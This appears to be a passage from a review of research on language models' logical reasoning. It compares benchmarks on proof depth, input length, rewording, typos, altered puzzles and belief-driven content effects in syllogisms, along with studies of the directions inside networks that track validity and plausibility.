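As the proofs got deeper, several models answered "unprovable" more and more often. At depths 16 to 18, Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6 overwhelmingly gave this answer, and at depth 22 DeepSeek-V4-Pro rejected 97 of the 100 provable queries. GPT-5.5 had a milder bias of the same kind. Al-Negheimish and colleagues suggest that the models were in effect giving up.

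Simple oversights could have the same result. A query is provable only if every branch ends in a fact, so a single gap makes it unprovable. A model that overlooked one needed rule in a thousand would complete only about 9% of the proofs at depth 22 and would wrongly find a gap in the rest. GPT-5.5's explanations fit this account. When it wrongly rejected a provable query, it typically began the proof correctly and then treated as missing a fact that was in the program.

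A model that rejects most queries will be right about many unprovable ones without having found the missing fact. At depth 22, GPT-5.5 correctly rejected 84 of the 100 unprovable queries, but it cited the missing fact in only 34 of those cases. In 21 it cited something that could be proved, in 15 its proof was vague or incomplete, and in 14 it gave no reasoning. When it named a specific obstacle, as it did in 55 cases, it was right 62% of the time. OpenAI releases only a summary of GPT-5.5's reasoning, so the true number of sound rejections may be higher than 34. The researchers also relied largely on GPT-5.5 itself to sort these explanations. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, whose full reasoning trace is public, did worse, citing the missing fact in 11% of its 91 correct rejections.

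The harm from this bias depends on the wording of the question. If the question is whether Alice may use the HR portal, a wrong "no" delays her. If a customs office asks whether a shipment can be shown to break a rule, the same mistake lets the shipment through.

### Depth and length

Deeper ProLong problems are also longer, and long inputs are harder in themselves because the model has to find each fact among thousands. The researchers first tried to separate the effects of depth and length statistically, but the two were too closely correlated (0.97) for the estimate to be reliable. That estimate attributed nearly all the decline to length.

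So they ran a second experiment. They generated 50 programs of depth 10 and asked about intermediate conclusions as well as the final one, so that queries of different depths shared the same text. The table gives the average accuracy of four open models in both experiments.

| Proof depth | Original problems | Same long program for every query |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99% | 86% |
| 2 | 99% | 83% |
| 4 | 98% | 77% |
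| 6 | 90% | 77% |
| 8 | 84% | 75% |
| 10 | 70% | 68% |

A query of depth 0 only requires checking whether a fact is on the list. The models answered 99% of these correctly in a program of 133 tokens and 86% in one of about 2,600, so accuracy falls with length even when there is nothing to deduce. The last column shows that accuracy also falls with depth when the text stays the same. In the researchers' statistical model, the two effects were of comparable size. The experiment did not include GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.7, and it stopped at depth 10, where those two models were still doing well.

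### A test on which the best models do not decline

*QMFOL* (Zheng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports a very different result at similar depths. Its generator produces formal logic problems of a chosen depth and width, where width is the number of extra "and" conditions and "or" alternatives attached to the rules. A language model turns each problem into English about food, animals, universities or mathematics. The model then translates the English back into logic, and a theorem prover checks that the answer hasn't changed. The test has 2,880 problems, with depth and width each ranging from 5 to 20 and up to 20 distractor rules. The model being tested must say whether a conclusion is true, false or unknown, so guessing gives about 33%.

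Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 99% and GPT-5.4, set to high reasoning effort, scored 97%. Both were stable up to depth 20 and width 20, but Qwen3.5-27B lost 9 points between the simplest and hardest combinations of depth and width, and DeepSeek-V3.2, with its reasoning mode on, lost 13. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 80% overall. With reasoning turned off, GPT-5.4 scored only 60%, 37 points lower than at high effort.

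The two tests mean different things by a depth of 20:

| | ProLong at depth 20 | QMFOL at depth 20 and width 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Rules needed for the proof | About 1,820 | 20 |
| Irrelevant rules | None | Up to 20 |
| Length of the input | About 46,000 tokens | About 1,400 tokens |
| What a statement can describe | One thing, or a relation between two | One thing |
| Language | Prolog | English |

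The hardest QMFOL problems have about as many rules as ProLong problems of depth 6 and about as many tokens as those of depth 8. The four open models in the ProLong follow-up still averaged 90% and 84% on the original problems at those depths. QMFOL also never requires a model to keep track of which of two names comes first. These differences could explain most of the disagreement, but this is an inference, since neither group ran the other's test. Qwen3.5-27B, the only model tested on both, scored 92% on QMFOL. On ProLong, the Qwen3.5 models often ran out of their 82,000 output tokens before reaching an answer, in some cases at depth 10. The disagreement is therefore more likely to come from the problems than from the choice of models.

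QMFOL also helps explain why longer inputs are harder. Adding twenty distractor rules, or about 600 tokens, reduced the accuracy of the older Qwen3-32B from 77% to 50%, while adding 600 tokens of filler instead reduced it only to 76%. At this scale, then, the difficulty comes from rules that resemble the relevant ones, and the rules in a ProLong program all look much alike.

Models taking QMFOL also tended to answer "unknown" when the right answer was "false". Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so on 30% of the false conclusions and GPT-5.4 at high effort on 6%. Refuting a conclusion takes more work than proving one, because the model has to derive a contradiction instead of reasoning directly from the premises to the conclusion. Some errors came from outside knowledge. DeepSeek-V3.2 with reasoning scored 97% on the university problems and 78% on mathematical ones with the same logic. In one of the mathematical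 problems, a premise is that every natural number is a multiple of 2, and the conclusion is that no natural number is a Mersenne number (a number of the form $2^n-1$). The premises don't define Mersenne numbers, so the expected answer was "unknown", but the model used the definition anyway and answered "true".

### Chains made of one repeated step

*How Well Do LLMs Perform on the Simplest Long-Chain Reasoning Tasks* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests models on long proofs in which every step is the same kind of inference, using statements of equality. Given that a = b, b = c and c = d, a model should conclude that a = d. Each problem states some randomly chosen equalities between up to 144 variables, and the model must say whether two of the variables are equal. The depth is the number of equalities on the shortest route between those two variables.

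DeepSeek-V3.2 without its reasoning mode was wrong about 4% of the time at depth 1, 58% at depth 2 and 85% at depth 3. Guessing would be wrong 50% of the time. Any two variables with a route between them are equal, so the right answer at every depth is "yes", and the model must have been answering "no" to most questions it could not answer directly from the list. This resembles the drift towards "unprovable" in ProLong, but it begins after one step. Chun Zheng and colleagues attribute it to a limit in the design of models that do not reason in writing. Their results count against such a general conclusion, because Gemini 3 Flash, which they placed in the same group, had a worst error rate of about 22%.

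Reasoning models did far better. At 144 variables, the error rates of GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek-V3.2 in reasoning mode peaked at around 1%. The May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1 was wrong in about 0.04% of cases at depth 3 and 0.78% at depth 7. The researchers describe this as errors multiplying along the chain, but if each step carried the same small independent risk, the error rate at depth 7 would be only about 0.09%. Something else must get harder as chains lengthen, perhaps finding the right chain among all the stated equalities. With rates this low, though, a handful of errors can change the pattern. When the researchers raised the number of variables to 200, R1's error rate exceeded 10% on the hardest sets of equalities, even when it was asked only one question at a time.

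*The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (Islam, Ameen and Hamid, 2026) tested 16 open models, most of them small enough to run on a home computer, on chains of up to 128 rules of the form "if X then Y", with random strings as names. At 128 steps, 14 of the models scored at least 95%. This is weak evidence that length hardly matters, because the correct answer to every one of these questions was "True", so a model that always answered "True" would have got full marks. The seven models without special reasoning training all scored 100% at this length, although their answers were limited to 128 tokens, too few to write out the chain. They may have combined the rules within a single pass, but the test cannot distinguish that from a habit of saying "True".

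Another part of the study uses a chain of five rules and adds a premise that contradicts one of the intermediate conclusions. In the delivery firm example, the rules imply that parcel 17 goes by van, the added premise states that it doesn't, and the question is whether it arrives the same day. The researchers counted only "Indeterminate" as correct. Of the seven models without reasoning training, six scored zero and one got a single trial right. The nine reasoning models scored between 8% and 73%.

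This is weak evidence of faulty deduction. In classical logic any statement follows from contradictory premises, so "True" is a defensible answer, and the instructions did not tell the models what to do about a contradiction. Islam and colleagues acknowledge both points. The experiment does show that these models rarely pointed out a problem with the premises without being asked, and a person relying on their answers would want to know about such a problem.

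### Room to write out the answer

A model can also fail a long problem simply because the answer exceeds its output limit. This was central to a dispute over *The Illusion of Thinking*, which Parshin Shojaee and colleagues at Apple published in June 2025. They gave reasoning models puzzles of increasing size and asked for a complete list of moves. The models solved small puzzles, but their accuracy fell to zero beyond a certain size. Near that size, their reasoning traces also began to get shorter, although the models were still well below their token limit.

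One of the puzzles was the Tower of Hanoi, a stack of disks of different sizes on one of three pegs. The player has to move the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. To move $n$ disks, the player moves the top $n-1$ out of the way, moves the largest, and then moves the $n-1$ back on top of it. Each extra disk doubles the number of moves and adds one, so $n$ disks take $2^n-1$ moves, or 32,767 for fifteen disks.

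Critics replied that no model could pass with 15 disks, because the list of moves would take about 330,000 tokens if each move takes ten, and the models had a limit of 64,000. Alex Lawsen, who wrote one of the replies, reported that models could solve the same puzzle if he asked for a short program that prints the moves. The objection to the scoring is fair, but such programs appear in many textbooks, and a model may just remember one.

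A second criticism concerned a river-crossing puzzle related to the missionaries and cannibals. The puzzle has no solution with six or more pairs of travellers and a boat that holds three, but the Apple researchers included such cases and counted them as failures.

The results for impossible crossings and for lists too long to print are therefore not evidence about how well models reason. The criticism does not explain the failures on medium-sized puzzles, however. Ten disks need 1,023 moves, or about 10,000 tokens, which fits easily within the output limit, and models were already failing at that size. Still, one wrong move makes the whole list wrong, so a model that got 99.9% of its moves right would solve only about 36% of ten-disk puzzles. Such a failure shows that the model cannot carry out a long procedure without mistakes, but it may still understand the procedure.

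The finding about shorter traces also holds up, and ProLong found something similar. ProLong capped most models at 64,000 output tokens and acknowledges that a higher cap might raise accuracy on the deepest problems. But GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-5.4-mini averaged fewer than 20,000 tokens at every depth, so they can't usually have stopped because of the cap. At depth 20, that is at most 11 tokens for each rule in the proof, hardly enough to write the steps down. Since a transformer needs written steps to follow long rule chains reliably, the models may have failed partly because they stopped too soon. If so, training them to keep going could help more than the fall in accuracy suggests.

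### Later models and outside solvers

The newest models in any of these studies are GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, both released in late April 2026. None of the studies included the later GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 or Gemini 4, so the depths at which accuracy falls may already be out of date. Results like these can change quickly, as they did on PrOntoQA, where the conclusion that progress had stalled lasted only a few months.

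A model can also pass the deduction to a conventional program. A Prolog interpreter solves even the largest ProLong problems in about half a second. McGinness and Baumgartner had three small models, each with fewer than 15 billion parameters, translate PrOntoQA problems into a standard format for the solver Z3. In one version, Z3 tested both the query and its negation. If both tests gave the same result, the translation contained an error, and the model could try to repair it. This arrangement was almost perfect and used roughly a fifth of the computation of DeepSeek-R1 working alone. However, the check misses translations that are consistent but wrong, and PrOntoQA's sentences are unusually easy to translate. For an actual access policy, somebody would still have to check that the formulas match what the firm intended.

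## Tests that keep the logic and change the wording

"Amy is in front of Bob" and "Bob is behind Amy" mean the same thing, so a system that deduces should reach the same answer from either sentence. Researchers call this invariance. The answer stays the same when a problem changes only in ways that don't affect the correct answer. To test it, they write matched pairs, two versions of one problem with the same correct answer, and score the two answers together. Rewording a problem doesn't change its facts or its conclusion, whereas a longer chain gives a model more inferences to make.

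### Scoring two answers together

Jiang and Zhai (2026), in *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, divide the pairs into three shares:

- R, where both answers are right
- D, where both are wrong
- U, where exactly one is right

Every pair belongs to one of these groups, so $R + D + U = 1$. A pair with one right answer counts half towards average accuracy, which is therefore $R + U/2$.

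Suppose two models each answer 100 pairs. The first gets both versions right in 70 pairs and both wrong in the other 30. The second gets both right in 40 pairs and exactly one right in 60. Both have an average accuracy of 70%, but in most pairs the second model's success depends on which version it receives. Something like this happened with GPT-5-mini, which scored 70.0% on the original wording of one test and 72.0% on the new wording, but got exactly one version right in 32.9% of pairs. A right answer became wrong in 278 pairs and a wrong answer became right in 314, so the changes nearly cancelled out in the overall score.

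Agreement between the two answers (R + D) can also mislead, because a model that always answers "yes" gives matching answers every time. Jiang and Zhai correct for the agreement expected by chance, which is $q^2 + (1-q)^2$ for a model that answers "yes" to a share $q$ of the questions, or 82% when $q$ is 0.9. On their corrected scale, 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Qwen3.5-9B averaged 0.00, although its two answers matched in 57.3% of pairs.

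### People standing in a line

The test behind these figures describes a line of people. A program picks an order, states who is in front of whom for each pair of neighbours, and shuffles the sentences. The model has to say whether the person at one end of the line is in front of the person at the other. A second version rewords some of the sentences, so that "Amy is in front of Bob" becomes "Bob is behind Amy", and shuffles them again, but keeps the same question. The test used 200 pairs of original and reworded problems at each of nine lengths, from 4 people to 1,024. Six models answered yes or no without writing any steps.

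GPT-4.1 got at least 94% right on the original wording for lines of up to 128 people. With 1,024 people, it scored 77.5% on the original wording and 68.5% on the new one. It got both versions right in 56.8% of pairs, exactly one right in 32.7%, and both wrong in 10.5%. Accepting only matching answers would have discarded about a third of the cases and raised accuracy on the rest to about 84%, but it would not have caught the pairs in which both answers were wrong.

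The researchers then replaced "in front of" and "behind" with "left of" and "right of" and kept everything else the same. The table gives averages over all nine lengths.

| Model | Front/behind, original version right | Front/behind, both versions right | Left/right, original version right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (minimal reasoning) | 94.1% | 83.6% | 80.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 93.1% | 85.4% | 70.9% |
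| Qwen3.5-27B | 81.4% | 63.2% | 86.2% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 75.9% | 59.9% | 79.1% |
| GPT-5-mini (minimal reasoning) | 70.0% | 54.6% | 70.5% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 55.6% | 33.2% | 64.2% |

With the new words, Qwen3.5-27B moved from third place to first, and GPT-4.1 fell behind its smaller version. GPT-4.1 answered "yes" to 78% of the left/right questions, although "yes" was correct for only half of them. A ranking of these models by their grasp of order would therefore depend on which pair of words the tester chose.

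Some of the inconsistency has nothing to do with wording, because language models usually generate text partly at random and can answer the same question differently. When the researchers sent GPT-4.1 the identical question twice, its answers matched 96.4% of the time, compared with 87.9% for the two wordings. For GPT-5-mini the figures were 75.1% and 67.1%, so about three quarters of its disagreements might have occurred without any rewording. Studies that ask each question only once cannot make this comparison.

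The test also has a shortcut, which Jiang and Zhai acknowledge. The people at the ends of the line each appear in only one sentence, while everyone else appears in two. If Amy's only sentence puts her in front of somebody, she must be first in the line, and so in front of everyone else. This inference is valid but uses only one of the 1,023 sentences, so a model can answer correctly without following the chain. When a model answers wrongly, the chain's length may not be the reason, because the model may have failed to find that one sentence or to see what it implied.

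An earlier version of the test had a worse flaw because it listed the names in the order the people stood. A copy of Qwen3.5-9B trained on that version scored at least 99% at every length, up to 2,048 people. When the researchers shuffled the list of names, its score fell to 62%. Qwen3.5-27B, which had not been trained on the test, also scored higher with the ordered list (90.5%) than with the shuffled one (77.3%), so it too had used the order as a clue. The researchers noticed the problem from the gap between matched versions before they found its cause.

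### What written reasoning and training changed

Letting a model reason in writing removed most of the errors. Across lines of up to 1,024 people, GPT-5.4 averaged 77.1% accuracy on the original front/behind wording with no reasoning, 97.7% at low effort and 99.9% at high effort. At high effort, its two answers matched in 99.4% of pairs. Most of the instability in the table may therefore come from answering without written reasoning. There was already reason to distrust such answers because of the limits on a single pass through the network.

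The result was different for lines of 2,048 people, where GPT-5.4 at high effort scored 94.0% on the original wording but only 65.0% on the new one. None of its answers hit the output limit. Length alone cannot explain the gap, since both versions are equally long. But Jiang and Zhai had also changed which sentences they reworded. In GPT-5.4's shorter tests, the reworded sentences all came from one end of the line, while at 2,048 people they were scattered at random. When GPT-5.4 ran without reasoning on shorter lines, scattering them lowered its score on the new wording from 82.6% to 74.9%. The drop at 2,048 may therefore be due as much to the mixture of phrases as to the number of people.

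Qwen3.5-27B, in reasoning mode with a 24,000-token limit, was almost never wrong when it finished. But it often did not finish, so it correctly answered only 87.0% of the original questions and 79.1% of the reworded ones.

Copies of Qwen3.5-9B trained on correct answers scored 100% on the relations they had practised, such as seniority, but did no better than before on front/behind. A copy trained by reinforcement learning, also without front/behind examples, improved from 55.6% to 81.2% on the original wording. This resembles the difference between imitation and reward in the ScaleLogic experiment, although here the two kinds of training also used different data. On problems with 256 or more people, the reward-trained copy's answers to the two wordings still agreed no more often than chance would predict.

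### Premise order and irrelevant facts

In *Premise Order Matters in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2024), Xinyun Chen and colleagues found that earlier models did best when the premises came in the order a proof would use them. Other orders could lower accuracy by more than 30%. The effect is much weaker in the ordering study, where shuffling the sentences without rewording them changed the accuracy of GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 by at most 1.4 points. Turning every sentence round lowered their accuracy by a further 9 and 11 points, respectively.

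This second effect suggests that the two models relied partly on where a name appears in a sentence. In the original version, the person at the front is always named first in the only sentence that mentions them. When every sentence is turned round, that person is always named second, and both models did worse. They still got more than 80% right, so they must also have taken some account of the words.

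The best-known study of reworded mathematics problems is GSM-Symbolic, which researchers at Apple published in October 2024. They turned 100 school problems into templates and generated new versions with different names and numbers. Scores varied from one version to another and were mostly lower than on the original problems. Adding a sentence that sounded relevant but did not affect the answer lowered scores much further. The researchers concluded that models match patterns from their training data instead of reasoning.

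Critics replied that much of the variation could be chance. A model that gets 90% of such problems right will usually score between about 84% and 96% on different sets of 100, even if every set is equally hard. Changing the numbers can also make the arithmetic harder, which makes the comparison unfair. Neither objection explains much of the larger drop in scores when irrelevant sentences are added.

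Irrelevant material still affects newer models. In *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025) added 60 irrelevant sentences to word problems that already mentioned one irrelevant person. The share of problems that DeepSeek-R1 solved at least once in five attempts fell from 75% to 50%, while o1's fell from 50% to 45%. Each condition had only 20 problems, so o1's drop was a single problem. In the ordering study, Jiang and Zhai added one sentence about unconnected people for each real premise. GPT-5's answers to different wordings then agreed slightly less often, 89.8% of the time compared with 92.9% before.

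### Typing errors and other noise

People who use a model make typos and phrase things oddly. Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) imitated this in *Brittlebench* by altering the questions in widely used tests of knowledge, mathematics and logic. They inserted typos and extra spaces, padded questions with quotation marks or blank lines, added emotional phrases, and had GPT-4o paraphrase the text. According to checks by a language model, and by human annotators for the riskiest changes, 99.8% of the altered questions kept all the crucial information.

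For each group of changes, the researchers found the change that lowered the score most on each of six multiple-choice tests, then averaged the drops. Spelling and spacing changes lowered scores by 6.5 points for Claude Opus 4.5 and 9.3 points for GPT-5, which was set to minimal reasoning. Paraphrases lowered them by only 0.4 points for Claude but 5.7 for GPT-5. Padding lowered the score of Llama 3.1-8B, a small open model, by 21.6 points. Because these figures average the worst cases, a typical typo lowers scores less.

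Romanou and colleagues found that a single kind of wording change altered the ranking of six open models in 63% of cases. Chance alone would have reordered some of the models, because each question was asked only once per version and some models had similar scores to begin with. The researchers estimate that wording accounts for about half of the variation for most of the open models and over a quarter for the commercial ones, but they treat these figures as upper limits for the same reason.

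Written reasoning helped less here than in the ordering study. With three of the most damaging spelling and spacing changes, it reduced Claude Opus 4.5's average loss only from 2.8 points to 2.4, possibly because typos make the model misread the question and careful reasoning from a misreading doesn't correct it.

### Famous puzzles with the difficulty removed

A small change to a well-known puzzle can alter which conclusions follow from it while leaving it looking the same. Malek and colleagues collected 97 such puzzles and edited each to make the answer obvious. In one, an island has 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons. When two of different colours meet, both turn into the third colour. The task is to work out whether they can all end up the same colour.

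They can't all become the same colour. If a purple and a yellow chameleon meet, each of those groups loses one and the maroon group gains two, so the difference between any two groups either stays the same or changes by three. If all the chameleons were one colour, the other two groups would be empty and the difference between them would be zero. The differences start at 2, 2 and 4, and adding or subtracting threes can't bring any of them to zero.

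The edited puzzle has 15 purple chameleons instead of 13, so the purple and yellow ones can pair off until all are maroon. OpenAI's o1 correctly answered yes, but for a bad reason. It worked out a quantity that never changes, found that this did not rule out an all-maroon island, and concluded that such an island was possible, even though something else could still have prevented it.

All ten models did worse on the easy versions than on the hard ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 93.8% to 62.9%, o3 from 87.6% to 74.2% and GPT-4o from 75.3% to 19.6%. On 22 of the 97 easy puzzles, o1 gave a wrong answer with a solution almost identical to the original puzzle's.

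The researchers also disguised 64 of the easy puzzles without changing their logic. The chameleons became football fans who switch teams when they meet. Every model tested scored 5 to 19 points higher on the disguised versions. Since the logic was the same, part of the trouble must have come from recognising the famous text. Even with the disguise, o1 got only 59% of these easy puzzles right. The effect was small for o3, which gained about three puzzles from the disguise and did about as well on this subset of easy puzzles (75%) as on the originals (73%). The newest models in the study, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, date from the spring of 2025, so these figures describe an earlier generation.

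### Misreading and bad inference

A model that answers as if there were still 13 purple chameleons may be reasoning correctly from the old number. Another may use the new number but draw a conclusion that doesn't follow. A user can catch the first error by asking the model to restate the problem, but catching the second requires a person or a theorem prover to check the steps.

In *LogicSkills*, Rabern, Mondorf and Plank (2026) tested nine models available in mid-2025 on three related abilities separately: translating a sentence into logical notation, picking out which of six conclusions followed from three to five premises, and constructing a counterexample to an invalid argument. Suppose every red-label parcel goes by van and parcel 17 goes by van, and someone concludes that parcel 17 has a red label. A counterexample would be a world with two parcels, 16 and 17, where both go by van but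 only parcel 16 has a red label.

Most models were good at judging conclusions but poor at building counterexamples. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about 95% on judging conclusions and 13% on counterexamples, and GPT-4o scored about 86% and 10%. The counterexamples had to follow a strict format, but 73% of the failed ones met that requirement and still did not refute the argument. Qwen3-32B was the exception, scoring nearly 90% on counterexamples. It also wrote about 7.5 times as much reasoning as the others on average.

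Rabern and colleagues infer that the models rely on surface patterns instead of the procedures logicians use. The models' translation scores support part of this. Gemini 2.5 Flash translated about 78% of sentences into formulas correctly, so if its errors were independent, it would get all four premises of an argument right only about 37% of the time. It cannot have reached its 95% score by translating the premises correctly first. It may still have understood the sentences, because people also follow arguments they could not write in symbols.

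Half of the translation and validity problems used invented words, as in "all raths are uffish". The models averaged 82.8% on conclusions with invented words and 81.1% on those with English ones, so their accuracy did not depend on familiar subject matter. In the ordering study, Qwen3.5-27B also did well with "more zorbic than", where "more" and "less" show how to reverse the sentence. But every model tested on "vorpward of" and its invented opposite "morpward of" did little better than chance across the two wordings, even though the instructions stated how the two were related.

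Some apparent errors come from a disagreement about what a sentence means. Jiang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Immediate Inference*, tested inferences from a single premise, such as from "all S are P" to "some S are P". This inference is valid in Aristotle's logic, but in modern logic it holds only if S has members, because "all S are P" also counts as true when there are no S. The test follows Aristotle's convention, and o3 scored 38% on this inference. It also did badly on the three other relations that assume S has members, but scored at least 98.8% on the remaining eight.

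This pattern suggests that o3 was applying the modern convention rather than reasoning badly. But it applied the convention inconsistently. In another part of the test, it accepted "all S are P, therefore some P are S" 96.8% of the time, and that inference also requires assuming that S has members. The questions were also about real classes that have members, such as mammals, so most people would have read them the older way.

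Changing the form of the answer can expose a different fault. Liu, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *From 0-Order Selection to 2-Order Judgment*, took multiple-choice questions from civil service and university entrance exams and turned the four options into numbered statements. The new options were claims about those statements, such as "I or III is true" or "II is false", and the model had to select every correct one. On hard questions, GPT-5.4 scored 57.5% in the usual format and 31.7% in the new one, while Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 56.8% to 26.7%. Shuffling the original options lowered no model's score by as much as two points.

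These are not matched pairs, because the new format requires extra steps and the models answered different questions in each format. Thirty graduate students scored 84.0% and 79.5% on a fixed set of 30 questions, whereas the models' questions depended on their earlier answers.

Liu and colleagues examined 408 failures and found that the model had misjudged one of the statements in only 21% of them. In 90%, it made a mistake in working out which options were correct, and some failures involved both faults. In 58% of responses, the model stopped after finding one or two correct options, although its reasoning had identified others. The researchers blame training on tests with a single right answer. If they are right, these models understood the question but misapplied the instruction to select every correct option.

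Measurements inside a network suggest another kind of failure. On short lines of people, Qwen3.5-9B answered "yes" to more than 90% of the front/behind questions. Yet for the original wording, a simple classifier that Jiang and Zhai trained on the network's internal values recovered the correct answer almost perfectly. The network contained the information needed to answer correctly, but its bias towards "yes" seems to have outweighed that information. The classifier did much worse on longer lines, so those errors probably began before the model reached the point of answering.

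## Believable conclusions, and what goes on inside the model

The models in the LogicSkills study judged arguments about "uffish raths" about as well as arguments in ordinary English. But nobody has beliefs about raths, and a familiar subject can distort judgment more when the reader already believes the conclusion is true or false. The tendency to judge an argument valid because its conclusion is believable is a content effect, which psychologists described in people decades before large language models existed.

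### Content effects in people

Jonathan Evans and colleagues published a classic experiment in 1983 on how believable conclusions affect reasoning, using syllogisms. A syllogism has two premises and a conclusion, and each sentence relates two classes by "all", "no", "some" or "some are not". For example, "No dogs are cats, no canines are cats, therefore some dogs are canines" is an invalid syllogism. The conclusion is true, but the premises don't support it. People often accept such an argument because they believe its conclusion.

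Peter Wason's selection task, from the 1960s, shows the influence of content in another way. Four cards, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other, show A, K, 4 and 7. The rule is that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other, and the task is to pick the cards that could disprove it. The right choice is A and 7, since only a vowel paired with an odd number breaks the rule, but people often pick A and 4. They do better when the cards stand for drinkers in a bar and the rule is that anyone drinking beer must be an adult. The right choice is then the beer drinker and the child, who correspond logically to A and 7.

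Many psychologists explain content effects with two kinds of thinking, a fast one that relies on what seems true and a slower one that can work through the logic. In 2024 Andrew Lampinen and colleagues reported that language models showed similar effects on both syllogisms and Wason's task. They first circulated those results in 2022, so the models they tested predated reasoning models.

### Measuring the effect in newer models

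Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025), in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, tested ten open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. Their 1,280 syllogisms cover all 64 possible pairs of premises and use words from ten sets of related classes, such as labradors, dogs and canines. Half the conclusions are true in the real world and half are false. The models had to answer "valid" or "invalid", either immediately or after writing out their reasoning. The table shows how often Qwen3-14B was right on the 384 arguments set aside for testing.

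| Argument | Example | Answering at once | After written reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, true conclusion | All labradors are canines, all labradors are dogs, so some dogs are canines | 97.3% | 95.3% |
| Valid, false conclusion | All canines are cats, all canines are dogs, so some dogs are cats | 60.9% | 92.5% |
| Invalid, true conclusion | No dogs are cats, no canines are cats, so some dogs are canines | 90.8% | 99.1% |
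| Invalid, false conclusion | All dogs are labradors, some labradors are not canines, so no dogs are canines | 97.1% | 99.9% |

The researchers define the content effect, CE, as the average gain in accuracy when belief and logic point the same way. If $A$ is the accuracy on a group of arguments, then

$$CE = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[(A_{\text{valid, true}} - A_{\text{valid, false}}) + (A_{\text{invalid, false}} - A_{\text{invalid, true}})\right]$$

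where "true" and "false" refer to the conclusion. For Qwen3-14B answering at once, this is half of (97.33 − 60.92) + (97.06 − 90.83), which comes to 21.3 percentage points, or 0.213. A value of 1 would mean that believability alone settled the verdict.

The model rejected 39% of valid arguments with false conclusions, which accounts for most of its content effect of 0.213. It was much less likely to accept an invalid argument because the conclusion was true, the error that people in the syllogism experiments are known for. The older Qwen2.5-32B often made both errors, and its content effect was 0.348.

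With written reasoning, the content effect of Qwen3-14B fell to 0.014. (The accuracies in the table give 0.018 and the paper's appendix has 0.017, but all three are close to zero.) Across the ten models, the effect ranged from 0.063 to 0.418 without written reasoning and from −0.006 to 0.147 with it. Only Qwen3-32B did not improve, and it had started with the smallest effect.

### A direction for "valid" and a direction for "true"

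Bertolazzi and colleagues then looked for the cause inside the models. At each layer, they took the activations (the list of numbers for a token) of the last token before the answer. They averaged these over all the arguments the model judged valid, then subtracted the average for those it judged invalid, which gave a "validity" direction for that layer. They calculated a "plausibility" direction in the same way from 1,056 single statements, such as "all evergreens are pines", which the model had to call true or false.

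Adding the validity direction to the activations should push the model towards answering "valid", and subtracting it should do the opposite. Pushing against the model's own verdict in this way reversed nearly every answer when done in the late layers, but had almost no effect in the early layers.

The researchers then added or subtracted the plausibility direction while the model was judging validity. In nine of the ten models, there was at least one layer where this reversed more than three quarters of the verdicts. The validity direction also changed judgements about whether a statement was true.

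The swap works because the two directions are similar. In the two models the paper examines most closely, their similarity was between 0.48 and 0.64, on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated ones. The researchers also derived directions from two other either-or questions, whether a request was harmful and which of two terms was broader. These scored between −0.17 and 0.13 against the validity direction, so the overlap doesn't arise with just any pair of questions. However, the words "valid" and "true" are also close in meaning, and the swap has its effect in late layers, where the model is about to produce one of them. Some of the overlap may therefore come from the answer words.

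Models and prompts with more similar directions also had larger content effects. An increase of 0.1 in similarity went with an increase of about 0.06 in the content effect, though the data are compatible with 0.01 to 0.10. Written reasoning nearly removed the bias from the answers but did not make the directions noticeably less similar. The paper doesn't explain why, but it reports that the activations lay further from the boundary between "valid" and "invalid" after written reasoning, so a slight pull from believability would change fewer verdicts.

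To remove the bias without written reasoning, the researchers subtracted the model's average activations on the true-or-false questions from its average on the validity questions. They multiplied the difference by 1.5 and added it to the activations at a single layer. This lowered the content effect from 0.213 to 0.043 in Qwen3-14B and from 0.348 to 0.072 in Qwen2.5-32B. The accuracy of Qwen2.5-32B barely changed, from 81.6% to 82.2%, so its errors had mostly spread across the four groups of arguments instead of disappearing. The paper reports a rise to 96.70% for Qwen3-14B, but it gives the same accuracy for written reasoning, so the figure may be a copying mistake. The researchers also chose the layer by comparing results across layers, which tends to make the method look more effective than it is.

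They suspect the confusion comes from training data. People who write down a valid argument usually believe its premises, so most valid arguments in a model's training text are also sound, and few reach false conclusions. Nobody has yet tested this by changing the training data.

### How a network completes a syllogism

In *Reasoning Circuits in Language Models* (2024), Kim, Valentino and Freitas traced the parts of a network that complete a syllogism. They looked for a circuit, a small set of components that accounts for most of a model's performance on a task. The main components are attention heads, the separate units that make up a layer's attention mechanism.

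Suppose the text is "all blints are sorves, all sorves are tams, therefore all blints are", and the network has to supply the next word. The circuit first repeats the first premise, which favours "sorves". Other heads then suppress "sorves", the term that both premises share. Finally, "mover" heads carry the remaining term, "tams", to the output. The mechanism doesn't depend on what the words mean, and the researchers found that the network still needed it for syllogisms about everyday things.

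With everyday subjects, however, stored beliefs interfere. According to the summary in *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11* (Akinfaderin and Diallo, 2026), other attention heads carry beliefs about the world that contaminate the circuit's output. This agrees with the overlap between validity and plausibility, although the two studies used different methods. The circuit also isn't a method of proof. If the second premise were "some sorves are tams", dropping the shared term would still leave "tams", but it wouldn't follow that all blints are tams.

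### A competition to remove the bias

SemEval, a yearly series of competitions in language processing, devoted Task 11 of its 2026 edition to content effects. Entrants had to determine whether syllogisms in varied everyday wording were valid. Other parts added irrelevant premises or used eleven languages besides English. Several teams used a language model to translate each syllogism into a standard form and an ordinary program to check whether it was valid.

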